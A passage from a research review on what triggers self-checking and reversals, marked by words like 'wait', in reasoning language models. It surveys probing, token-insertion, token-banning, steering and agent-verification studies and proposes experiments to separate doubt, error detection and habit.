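| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, numbers altered before the boundary | Answer unchanged, numbers altered after it |
|---|---|---|
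| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier reasoning clearly matters more, but the comparison is uneven. When Scalena and colleagues altered the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model could not catch the damage in a later check, when a check would be most useful. Altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the model does not simply ignore what it writes after settling. Scalena and colleagues also caution that the later reasoning may have other uses, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

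### Confidence over a whole trace

The strongest case that "wait" marks a real change of mind comes from *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026). They studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions and trained probes to predict the model's final choice from its activations so far. A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the steps where the trace changed direction by backtracking, reconsidering, or reporting a sudden realization.

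The main comparison used R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge. In 215 of the 522 traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. The table compares these with the other traces.

| Type of step | Per 100 steps, confident throughout | Per 100 steps, other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Realization | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 |
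| All three | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that steps that look like a change of direction reflect real uncertainty, and write that they appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief. The counts support a weaker claim. These steps are a little more than twice as common when the model is less sure, but they still make up one in 50 steps when the probe registers no serious doubt at any point.

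The counts also allow a rough estimate of what one such step reveals. About 41% of the traces were confident throughout. If the two groups of traces were equally long, about 24% of all the marked steps would come from confident traces:

(0.41 × 2.0) / (0.41 × 2.0 + 0.59 × 4.5) ≈ 24%

Seeing one of these steps lowers the chance that the model was confident all along from 41% to 24%. The true chance is probably below 24%, because less confident traces are likely to be longer and contain more of these steps.

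This comparison is between whole traces, but a particular "wait" marks a change of mind only if the probe's prediction moves at about the same time. Boppana and colleagues tested this by looking for shifts of at least 20 percentage points from one step to the next and checking whether a marked step fell within ten steps. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In gpt-oss-120b, the marked steps tended to come before the shifts. Changing the window or the threshold altered the results substantially, and the researchers conclude that there is no consistent local link.

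Their examples include one of each kind of trace. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in one option stayed above 90%. When asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code, R1 first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 its reasoning mentioned the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed along with the text.

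### Why the studies seem to disagree

| Study | What counts as a marker | What it is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | The word "wait" | A jump in the probability of the right answer | "Wait" appears on both sides of the jump |
| Scalena and colleagues | "Wait", "but" and similar words near the start of a sentence | The point where the model's final answer settles | Similar rates before and after |
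| Boppana and colleagues | Steps that a language model judges to change direction | The probe's confidence over the whole trace | About twice as common in less confident traces |

The results in the last two rows are compatible, because one compares parts of the same trace and the other compares different traces. Suppose a model writes two markers per 100 steps on questions it finds clear and 4.5 on questions it finds doubtful, and spreads them evenly through each trace. Markers would then be more common in doubtful traces, as Boppana and colleagues found, and equally common before and after the answer settles, as Scalena and colleagues found. A marker would indicate that the model found the question doubtful, but not when it changed its mind.

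The choice of marker probably matters too. Gemini was asked to find backtracking and reconsideration, so it could skip a "wait" that only introduces a routine check. Scalena and colleagues counted every sentence that opened with a listed word, which includes many routine checks and some ordinary uses of "but". If routine checks greatly outnumbered real reversals, this broader count would hide a link between reversals and shifts in the answer.

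The tasks differ too. Many MMLU questions test recall, and R1 often has the answer before it starts to reason. Scalena and colleagues excluded most such traces, so they could not have seen the contrast between confident and doubtful traces that Boppana and colleagues report. But the task can't be the whole explanation, because both studies used GPQA-Diamond, and on it neither found a consistent link between markers and the moment of change.

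### Adding the word

If "wait" only marks a change that has already happened inside the model, forcing the word into a trace should have little effect. In *s1*, an early test of this from January 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning traces. Whenever the model was about to end its thinking, they blocked the closing token and inserted "Wait" instead. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After the added "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

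The technique raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. Scores rose by 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 3 points on GPQA-Diamond. On AIME, the improvement levelled off after six added "Waits". Blocking too many attempts to end thinking could send the model into repetitive loops.

Later work found less benefit. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined s1's published outputs and found that most answers stayed the same. The model's answers varied on two problems. It solved one of them after one added "Wait" and only the other after two. Wu also tested four other models on AIME 2024, adding "Wait" after their complete responses.

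| Model | Accuracy at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| Distill 32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

Distill 32B, the only one of the four models that habitually wrote "wait" at length, almost never changed its answer. It had probably checked the answer several times before it finished, so it found little new when prompted to check again. The ordinary Qwen models changed their answers more often and became slightly more accurate. In a simpler example, a model asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger started with the wrong answer, corrected it after one "Wait" and went back to it after a later one.

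A fuller instruction can help a weaker model more. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answer MATH-500 problems, then asked it again with a cue beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with about 50,600 answers changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. On cryptic crosswords, gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. The gain on mathematics was larger when the first response had high entropy. However, it reflects both the cue and a second attempt, so it doesn't show the effect of "wait" alone.

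These results, together with Tsui's finding that an added "Wait" helps models correct planted errors, show that the word can start a change of mind as well as accompany one. How often it does so depends on whether the answer is wrong and whether the model can recognize that on rechecking. But an experimenter may insert "Wait" after any internal state, including complete confidence, so these experiments can't reveal what state the model is usually in when it writes the word itself.

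### Banning the word

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. Their method, NoWait, makes it almost impossible for the model to choose any of 17 listed words. It covers much more than "wait", as the list also includes "hmm", "but", "check", "maybe", "again" and "now". The table gives the changes in tokens and accuracy (in percentage points) on three mathematics competitions.

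| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | −30% tokens, +4.3 points | −16%, −2.0 | −31%, +1.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −29%, +6.0 | −26%, −0.7 | −23%, +3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | −13%, −0.8 | −16%, +2.0 | −14%, −2.2 |

Each AIME score comes from five runs on 30 problems, so a two-point difference is only three attempts out of 150. It is safer to say that accuracy stayed about the same than that the ban improved it. Any trace that reached the 32,768-token limit before finishing counted as wrong, so shorter traces could score better simply by finishing.

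The ban lowered scores more on questions about images. Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about pictures as well as text, wrote about half as many tokens on average and lost 3.4 points. On the benchmark where its responses shrank most, by 60%, it lost 7.3 points.

Smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, also did worse, losing more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Alibaba trained them to imitate larger models, while it trained Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning. Wang, Feng and colleagues infer that models trained by imitation depend more on the banned words. That is plausible, but the imitating models are also smaller, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training method from that of size.

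If the banned words marked necessary changes of mind, one might expect a much larger loss in the big models too. But banning a word does not stop a model from doing what the word usually introduces. Consider how the ban works. If the banned tokens have a total probability of B, each permitted token v gets

p′(v) = p(v) / (1 − B)

Suppose that after an answer the model gives "Wait" a probability of 70%, "But" 10%, "So" 12% and "Let" 8%. If we ban "Wait" and "But", "So" rises to 60% and "Let" to 40%. "So" may lead to the end of the trace, while "Let" may lead to "Let me redo the sum". The ban doesn't change the activations that made "Wait" likely, and later tokens can still draw on them.

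An example from Qwen3-32B fits this account. Under the ban, the model still discarded a false solution to an equation and checked its final result by substituting it into both original equations. Without the ban, it worked through essentially the same algebra five times. In this case, the ban removed repetition and left the useful check. This result also agrees with Kou and colleagues' finding that training can greatly improve models that hardly ever write "wait".

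Hwang and colleagues ran a similar test and found larger losses. For each model, they banned five words it used more often in traces with wrong answers. Average accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for Distill 32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B, but rose by one point for s1.1-32B. These results are weak evidence about "wait", however. QwQ-32B's list didn't include the word, but did include "The", "This", "In" and "If". Distill 32B's list had "Wait" along with "In" and "If". Blocking ordinary words like these may disrupt a model's reasoning for reasons unrelated to self-checking.

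### Whether a change of strategy improves the answer

A change of mind is not necessarily an improvement. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro searched more than a million traces for places where the model switched strategies. They trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each trace contained a change of strategy, and counted a trace only if it also contained a verbal cue such as "wait" or "actually".

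Such changes appeared in only 6.3% of traces. On mathematics, traces that contained one were much less accurate.

| Model, on MATH-500 | Traces with a change of strategy | Accuracy without one | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

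Part of the gap arises because models change strategy more often on problems that are hard for them. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces of the same problem, the gap for the smallest model shrank from about 18 percentage points to about 8. The remaining gap does not prove that changing strategy did harm, because a model has more reason to change strategy after a bad start, and such an attempt will often fail whatever the model does next.

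On crosswords, the smallest model was right in 20.1% of traces with a change and 9.6% of those without. This difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the clue. Across all three tasks, the same model's accuracy was 2.6% with a change and 16.4% without, the starkest contrast in the study. That comparison is misleading because more than four-fifths of the traces with a change came from Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing either way.

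Uncertainty also didn't consistently lead to changes of strategy. An increase of one standard deviation in token entropy doubled the odds of a change in crosswords but reduced them by about 40% in mathematics. As with answer proposals, entropy seems to be a poor measure of the kind of doubt that might make a model turn back.

These findings apply only partly to the long bursts of a reasoning model. Most of the traces came from small models that had not first been trained on long reasoning traces. R1 scored about 54%, far below the 97.3% that Muennighoff and colleagues list for it on the same benchmark, so the token limits or strict answer matching probably changed the task. The counts do suggest that "wait" is different from a change of strategy. The judge found such a change in at most about 5% of R1's traces, although R1 is well known for using the word often.

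### What one "wait" tells a reader

A single "wait" is modest evidence that a trace will end in a wrong answer. Hwang and colleagues measured the average probability that Distill 32B gives the word at the start of a paragraph. It was 25.8% in traces that ended wrong and 15.4% in traces that ended right. If one answer in five is wrong, then a paragraph chosen at random that opens with "Wait" belongs to a wrong trace with a probability of

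(0.2 × 0.258) / (0.2 × 0.258 + 0.8 × 0.154) ≈ 30%

One "wait" raises the chance of a wrong answer from 20% to about 30%. A second would add less, because uses in the same trace are not independent. In QwQ-32B, "Alternatively" was the word that best distinguished wrong traces from right ones, so a reader can't apply one model's calculation to another.

When a model writes "wait", its answer will probably stay the same, especially if it has already stated one, since most rechecks confirm what they test. Before the model states an answer, "wait" more often introduces a new consideration, and the model may still be choosing between answers. But the position of "wait" doesn't reliably show whether the model is still deciding, because a model can settle on an answer long before it writes one.

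In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) describe four "Waits" from one trace. They judged the two near the start productive and the two later ones wasteful. One of the early ones led the model to discover that it had misread something. At the last one, the model questioned a step it had already confirmed, which took about 700 tokens. The model had given the two productive uses a higher probability than its average token, and the two wasteful ones a far lower probability.

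This is only one trace, but it suggests that a burst can start without doubt, a mistake or a strong habit. Because sampling is random, the model will sometimes produce "Wait" even when the word is improbable. If it has a 5% probability at each of ten points, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Once it is in the text, the model is likely to continue with a check.

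A "wait" is therefore a sign that a check or a new consideration is coming, and that the model is somewhat more likely than usual to be unsure about the question. Readers can tell whether the model changed its mind only by comparing the answer or step before the word with the one after it.

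## What the mix of checking and revising says about the trigger

In Cheng and colleagues' counts, models often check an answer but seldom change it. This suggests two triggers, a common one, such as doubt or habit, that starts checks, and a rare one, such as a detected mistake, that makes the model change its answer. But a single trigger could produce the same mix if it only starts the check and the model then revises or keeps its answer depending on the result.

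Suppose a trace contains C checks, a share f of them report an error, and every reported error leads to a reversal. If the model also makes D reversals without checking first, the total number of reversals is

R = f · C + D

If a single trigger starts checks, the model makes no reversals without a check, so D is zero. A trace with 20 checks and 2 reversals fits that account if 10% of the checks report an error. It fits the two-trigger account equally well if 5% do and the model makes the other reversal without a check. The totals therefore can't distinguish the two accounts, and we need to know where checks start and what comes before each reversal.

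### What each view predicts

| View | Where checks start | When reversals come |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Wherever confidence is low, whether the work is right or wrong | Only after a check fails |
| Error detection | Soon after mistakes, aimed at the faulty step | Soon after mistakes, sometimes with no separate check |
| Habit | At regular places, such as after each answer, whatever the state of the work | When a routine check happens to fail |

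If low confidence or habit triggers self-checking, reversals are by-products of checks. They should then be rare when the work is mostly right, and a model that checks more should also revise more. Only error detection would explain why a model writes "17 × 4 is 68, not 58" without first announcing a check.

The local checks that Lee and colleagues describe, which can correct a step while the model is still working, look like error detection. Checks of a finished answer look more like habit or lingering doubt, because they mostly end by restating the answer whether or not it is right. But one trigger could account for both kinds of check. A fresh step has had less scrutiny than a finished answer, so checking it is more likely to turn up an error.

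### Starting a check and finding an error

These steps are easier to separate when something outside the model can establish whether its work was right. Luo, Wei and colleagues (*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, 2026) separated them this way for terminal agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer and reading the output. They ran ten agents three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1.

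Three language models read each record and identified the moment when the agent first had a complete solution. Luo and colleagues then replayed the agent's commands up to that moment on a fresh machine and ran the benchmark's official test to see whether the solution was right before the agent began checking it. The models also recorded whether the agent's first round of checks exposed an error.

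| Agent | First solution correct | Started a check | Wrong solutions detected | Correct solutions passed | Detected errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 99.6% | 69.8% | 92.6% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 99.6% | 63.4% | 90.4% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 100% | 53.8% | 93.1% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 100% | 49.6% | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 90.3% | 49.4% |

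The agents checked almost every solution, so their decision to check can't have depended much on whether the solution was right. About a third of first solutions were correct. Even if every unchecked solution was correct, the agents still checked more than 98% of the correct ones, and a detected mistake can't have started those checks.

Habit is the simplest explanation for universal checking. The low-confidence view can also explain it, if agents are never confident enough in an untested solution to stop. The software that connected the agents to the terminal included no instruction to verify their work, though Luo and colleagues acknowledge that other software might change how often they do so. Running a test takes little effort and is informative, so an agent that always does it may simply have learned a sensible routine.

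An agent can also be better at detecting its errors but worse at repairing them. GPT-5.5 detected half of its wrong solutions and repaired three-quarters of the errors it detected, while Qwen3.5-9B detected more and repaired far fewer. GPT-5.5, the stronger agent, probably detected fewer because it had already avoided the obvious mistakes, and the subtler ones that remained were harder to catch.

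The 61% detection rate covers a whole round of checks, which may include several commands. An error counts as detected if the output shows it, even if the agent overlooks it, so agents may notice their errors less than 61% of the time.

When the averages are combined, about 45% of first rounds reported an error, but Long and colleagues found that rechecks in mathematics traces seldom led to a correction. The agents' first solutions were wrong about two times in three, while most of the steps a model rechecks in a mathematics trace are right. So the mix of clean and failed checks depends heavily on the quality of the work and can change a great deal without any change in the trigger.

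### How doubt alone can produce mostly clean checks

The earlier illustration of a model that checks until it is confident enough left out false alarms, which the agents' average rates make it possible to include. This time the imagined model gives its answer a 70% chance of being right, its confidence is accurate, and it stops at 95%. Each check reports no error on 90.25% of right answers and 38.57% of wrong ones. Every clean check then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by

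0.9025 / 0.3857 ≈ 2.34

The starting odds are 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, and the odds at 95% are 19.

| Clean checks so far | Chance that the answer is right | Chance that the next check is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 74.7% |
| 1 | 84.5% | 82.2% |
| 2 | 92.7% | 86.5% |
| 3 | 96.8% | (the model stops) |

About three-quarters of first checks report no error, and the model needs three clean checks in a row. Multiplying the values in the last column gives 53%, so slightly more than half of the bursts contain only checks that confirm the answer.

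In the other bursts, a check reports an error, but some of those reports are false alarms. If we count every check up to the first report, only 12% uncover a real mistake. That fits Long and colleagues' finding, but it does not confirm the low-confidence view, because the 70% and 95% figures are invented and the rates come from a different kind of task. The illustration does show that most checks in a burst can look needless even when doubt is the only trigger, so the scarcity of reversals is not evidence of a second trigger.

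Nor does it rule out habit. A model that always checked three times, unless it found an error sooner, would produce exactly the same figures here. The two views differ only when the starting confidence changes:

| Starting confidence | Clean checks needed to reach 95% | Checks from a fixed habit of three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3 |
| 70% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 3 |

If doubt controls the burst of self-checking, the number of checks should fall as the model's initial confidence rises. Most studies report how many checks succeed, which can't show whether this happens.

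### When repeated checks share a blind spot

Like the earlier calculation, this one treats each check as independent evidence. In the extreme case, where every later check is bound to repeat the first result, the chance that the answer is right stays at 84.5% however many times the model checks. A model that wrongly treated those checks as independent would put the chance at 96.8% after three checks and stop.

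There is a middle case. Suppose that after a clean check, each further check has a 50% chance of merely repeating that result and a 50% chance of being a fresh test. The odds then rise by a factor of only

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9025) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3857) ≈ 1.37

per additional clean check. The chance of being right goes from 84.5% to 88.2%, 91.1%, 93.4% and 95.1%, so the model needs five checks instead of three. A shared blind spot can thus make a burst longer if the model allows for it, or give the model false confidence if it does not.

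There is good evidence that models are worse at catching their own errors than those of other models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from six models, including itself, in a fresh conversation. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were consistently higher when the judge had produced it. The judges were not told who wrote each answer, so a plausible reason is that whatever led a model to the error also made it look right on review.

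*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the lists of defects that language models found in different reviews. For two reviews by the same model, the overlap was 52.2%, measured as the number of defects in both lists divided by the number in either. If the lists are equally long, about 69% of the defects in each also appear in the other. Some of this agreement is harmless, since two good reviews should both include an obvious defect, but the overlap shows that a second review by the same model is far from independent.

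Switching to another model may not remove the problem either. The same paper cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard in that analysis, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The terminal agents' rates are probably too high for a model that rechecks its working in text. Such a model can check 17 × 4 only with its own arithmetic, while an agent can run a compiler, whose output doesn't depend on the model's mistaken belief. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, a proof assistant rejected one line of an agent's formal proof that addition can be done in either order, and the agent fixed the line.

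This limits what the low-confidence view can explain. Doubt may start a series of checks, but a model that weighs evidence well should not become much more confident by repeating the same calculation. If models stop after several near-identical checks, either their confidence rises more than it should or something else, such as habit or the length of the trace, ends the burst.

### Separate directions for doubt and backtracking

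Another way to look for two triggers is to check whether the model represents doubt and backtracking separately. In 2025 work on steering vectors, Venhoff and colleagues looked for such representations in three models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces. They used 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to creative problem solving, and had GPT-4o label the resulting traces.

For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over the labelled passages, including the token just before each passage, and subtracted the average over all traces. They then estimated the layer where the resulting direction most affected the model's next token. In two of the models, this layer was the same for uncertainty and backtracking, and in the third the two layers were adjacent.

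On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking direction increased the share of text in which the model backtracked, and subtracting it reduced that share. The uncertainty direction did the same for stated doubt. Venhoff and colleagues report a "moderate positive correlation" between the two directions in both models for which they made the comparison, whereas the directions for most other pairs of behaviours overlapped little. They suggest this is because models often express doubt before changing course. They still conclude that backtracking and uncertainty are fundamentally different mechanisms, citing the steering results.

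The steering results do not establish that, because Venhoff and colleagues measured each direction's effect only on the corresponding behaviour. If adding the uncertainty direction also made the model backtrack more, doubt could be a common cause of both. The directions are also averages over the passages themselves, so they may partly reflect how a model words a reversal rather than what triggered it. The scheme has no label for verification, so the experiment compares doubt with backtracking rather than checking with revising.

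A small overlap between two directions would not prove that they work separately. In Cheng and colleagues' models, the confidence direction and the stopping direction were almost perpendicular in the layers where the confidence direction worked best, with a cosine similarity that averaged 0.028 and never exceeded 0.122. Yet both directions changed the probability of a backtracking word by about the same amount. Two nearly perpendicular directions can therefore lead to the same behaviour, perhaps because one feeds into the other in a later layer.

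### One direction that reduces both

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the reasoning steps of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. GPT-5 sorted the steps into reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking (switching to a new approach) and everything else. The features most active during reflection overlapped considerably with those most active during backtracking, and both overlapped much less with those most active during other steps.

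They then searched for features that made the model's next-token probabilities less spread out, and called the result a confidence vector. Steering with it reduced both behaviours. The table compares unsteered responses with responses steered in the direction that reduced these behaviours. KnowLogic tests everyday logical reasoning.

| Benchmark | Reflection steps | Backtracking steps | Reflection steps per backtracking step |
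|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 90.5 → 33.8 | 35.5 → 5.9 | 2.6 → 5.7 |
| GPQA | 53.2 → 37.3 | 11.8 → 6.9 | 4.5 → 5.4 |
| KnowLogic | 35.6 → 20.0 | 5.4 → 3.5 | 6.6 → 5.7 |

One intervention changed both checking and revising, which is better evidence for a common trigger than the overlap between directions. Accuracy on AIME fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

If doubt only starts checks, and a fixed share of checks fail, reflection and backtracking should fall in proportion, and the ratio in the last column should stay the same. On AIME, backtracking fell much more than reflection, but the ratio changed less on GPQA and moved the other way on KnowLogic. These results are too inconsistent to show whether higher confidence also makes a model less likely to accept that a check has failed, or whether switching approach has a further trigger of its own.

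The vector may also simply favour calculation over words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". That would reduce checking and backtracking together even if they had separate triggers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found the vector by looking for low entropy in the last layer, just before the model chooses a word. After steering, fewer steps opened with "Wait" or "Alternatively" and more opened with numbers. This objection applies less to Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction, which worked mainly in the middle layers, but they did not count checking and backtracking separately.

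Other studies have the same difficulty. *ReflCtrl* (2025) reports that a model's activations along a reflection direction predict whether its answer is correct, and interprets this as evidence that uncertainty triggers reflection. But a signal that the model had detected a mistake would also predict correctness. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identified attention heads, small components that each control which earlier text a layer draws on, whose activity predicted "non-linear" steps. Suppressing or amplifying the most predictive 7% of heads changed the number of such steps, while changing the least predictive 7% made little difference. The researchers labelled a step non-linear if it contained a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which grouped checks with reversals. They would therefore have found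 such heads whether or not the two behaviours shared a trigger.

### Reversals that come in clusters

The timing of reversals provides a different kind of evidence. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied 6,000 traces in which Qwen3-8B attempted 60 AIME problems, 100 times each. They had the same model, with its thinking turned off, give every line of each trace a backtracking score from 0 to 100. Lines above a chosen threshold count as reversals, and two successive reversals belong to the same cluster if they start no more than 500 words apart. (The study calls these clusters "bursts", but they differ from bursts as defined here, because they can occur before the model has any answer.)

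The next table uses thresholds of 50 and 60, which exclude most routine checks. The table shows a range where the two thresholds gave different values. A cluster here contains at least two reversals.

| | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, wrong | AIME 2025, correct | AIME 2025, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with any reversal | 77–80% | 98–99% | 81–84% | 98–99% |
| Median position of the first reversal, in words | about 2,500 | about 3,500 | about 2,100 | about 3,500 |
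| Clusters per trace | 1.2 | 3.9–4.0 | 1.3–1.4 | 3.3–3.4 |
| Share of reversals inside clusters | 47–50% | 79–80% | 52–56% | 77–78% |
| Chance that a line in the last twentieth is a reversal | 1.6–1.7% | 9.5–9.9% | 1.0–1.2% | 5.0–5.3% |

Most correct traces contain a reversal, and it tends to come earlier than the first reversal in a wrong trace, so a reversal alone is not a sign of failure. Wrong traces differ because the model keeps reversing, often close to the end. The same contrast in the number of clusters appeared in 11 other model-benchmark combinations, though it was weaker on GPQA-Diamond, where traces are shorter.

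Trace length explains part of the difference. On AIME 2024, the median wrong trace had about 14,900 words and the median correct one about 5,750. Dividing the average number of clusters by these lengths gives roughly 0.27 clusters per 1,000 words in wrong traces and 0.21 in correct ones. On AIME 2025, the two rates are almost equal. The last row of the table is stronger evidence because it gives a rate per line, which longer traces don't inflate.

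New clusters also start late more often in wrong traces. On AIME 2024, an average of about 0.22 clusters started in the last twentieth of a wrong trace, compared with 0.04 in a correct one. The last twentieth of a typical wrong trace has about 2.6 times as many words as that of a typical correct one, so the rate per word is roughly twice as high.

A cluster of revisions suggests that the revisions aren't removing whatever triggers them. Suppose each attempt has a probability r of fixing the problem, and the trigger fires again whenever an attempt fails. The expected number of attempts is then 1/r, so the model needs two on average if half succeed and five if one in five succeeds. This would make an early, isolated reversal a successful repair and a late cluster a series of failed ones.

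Both doubt and error detection could work like this. A model may remain unsure after every revision, or it may keep detecting a contradiction that it can't resolve. One of the study's examples looks like the second case. While looking for a number whose fourth power plus one is divisible by 17², the model derives an equation with no solution. It then recalls a theorem that guarantees one, and writes, "Wait, wait, maybe my error is in the initial steps." It has detected that something is wrong but hasn't located the mistake. The trace eventually gives 134, though the correct answer is 110.

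That example also shows a weakness in the measure. The model works through one contradiction over four lines, which count as four reversals and so as a cluster. Some clusters may be single episodes like this one, spread over several lines, rather than repeated failures to repair. The scores also come from a model, and there are no human labels to test them against. "Verify" and "check" are among the most common words in the scoring model's summaries of high-scoring lines, so some of the apparent reversals are probably checks.

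A model that has just written "Wait" may also be more likely to write it again, which could contribute to the clusters. This alone would not explain why clusters are more common late in wrong traces. But the figures pool all 60 problems, and wrong traces come disproportionately from the hard ones, where a model may have learned to write more reversals. Comparing right and wrong traces on the same problem would partly control for difficulty.

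### Experiments that would separate the views

Doubt and mistakes usually occur together, so an experimenter has to vary them independently to tell which one triggers self-checking. *Nudgeability* (2026) does this kind of test for a different decision, whether a reasoning model delegates a task. It varies the confidence signals shown to the model in paired tests, and finds that models follow the signals without tracking their own competence. Theron's test came closer to self-checking by inserting doubt after both right and wrong steps, but it used models without reasoning training.

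The simplest experiment on bursts would combine two methods that researchers have already used separately. The experimenter would plant one error in a copy of a worked solution that ends in an answer, then steer the model's latent confidence up or down at the end of both the original and the copy. The table gives invented rates at which the model would then start a check.

| If the trigger is | Correct work, confidence raised | Correct work, confidence lowered | Planted error, confidence raised | Planted error, confidence lowered |
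|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 10% | 70% | 10% | 70% |
| Error detection | 10% | 10% | 70% | 70% |
| Habit | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Doubt and error detection together | 10% | 50% | 50% | 85% |

A complication is that a planted error may itself lower the model's confidence. The error would then set off a check, but only through doubt. To test for this, the experimenter could hold the activations at a fixed value along the confidence direction:

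h′ = h − (h · u)u + k · u

Here h is the model's activations, u is the confidence direction scaled to length 1, and k is the same number in every run. If planted errors no longer make checks more common, they affected checking by changing the model's confidence. If they still do, either mistakes can also lead to checks in another way, or one direction does not fully capture the model's confidence, a possibility Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

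The experiment should also use the model's own mistakes, since models often fail to detect these. It should record whether the model corrects the error, because Phan and colleagues found that a model can reach the right answer without writing a correction. Counting only visible reversals would miss any detection in those cases.

The experimenter could test habit more directly by also varying the style, for example by opening the trace with "To" or "Okay", while keeping the worked solution, the error and the confidence setting the same. Any difference in the rate of checks would then come from the style.

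*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models to judge their own solutions and reports that they became better at finding and correcting errors during reasoning. It suggests that the models had begun to start checks where they detected possible errors and ran fewer checks that found nothing. If so, running the same experiment before and after this training should show that planted errors have a larger effect afterward and that the models check correct work less often.

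In a final experiment, the experimenter could wait for a reversal within a cluster that fails to fix a mistake, then insert the correct repair and keep the model's confidence low by steering. If the model moves on, the unrepaired mistake was driving the cluster. If it goes back again within the next 500 words, doubt or habit was enough to keep the cluster going, and repeating the test with confidence raised would help show which.
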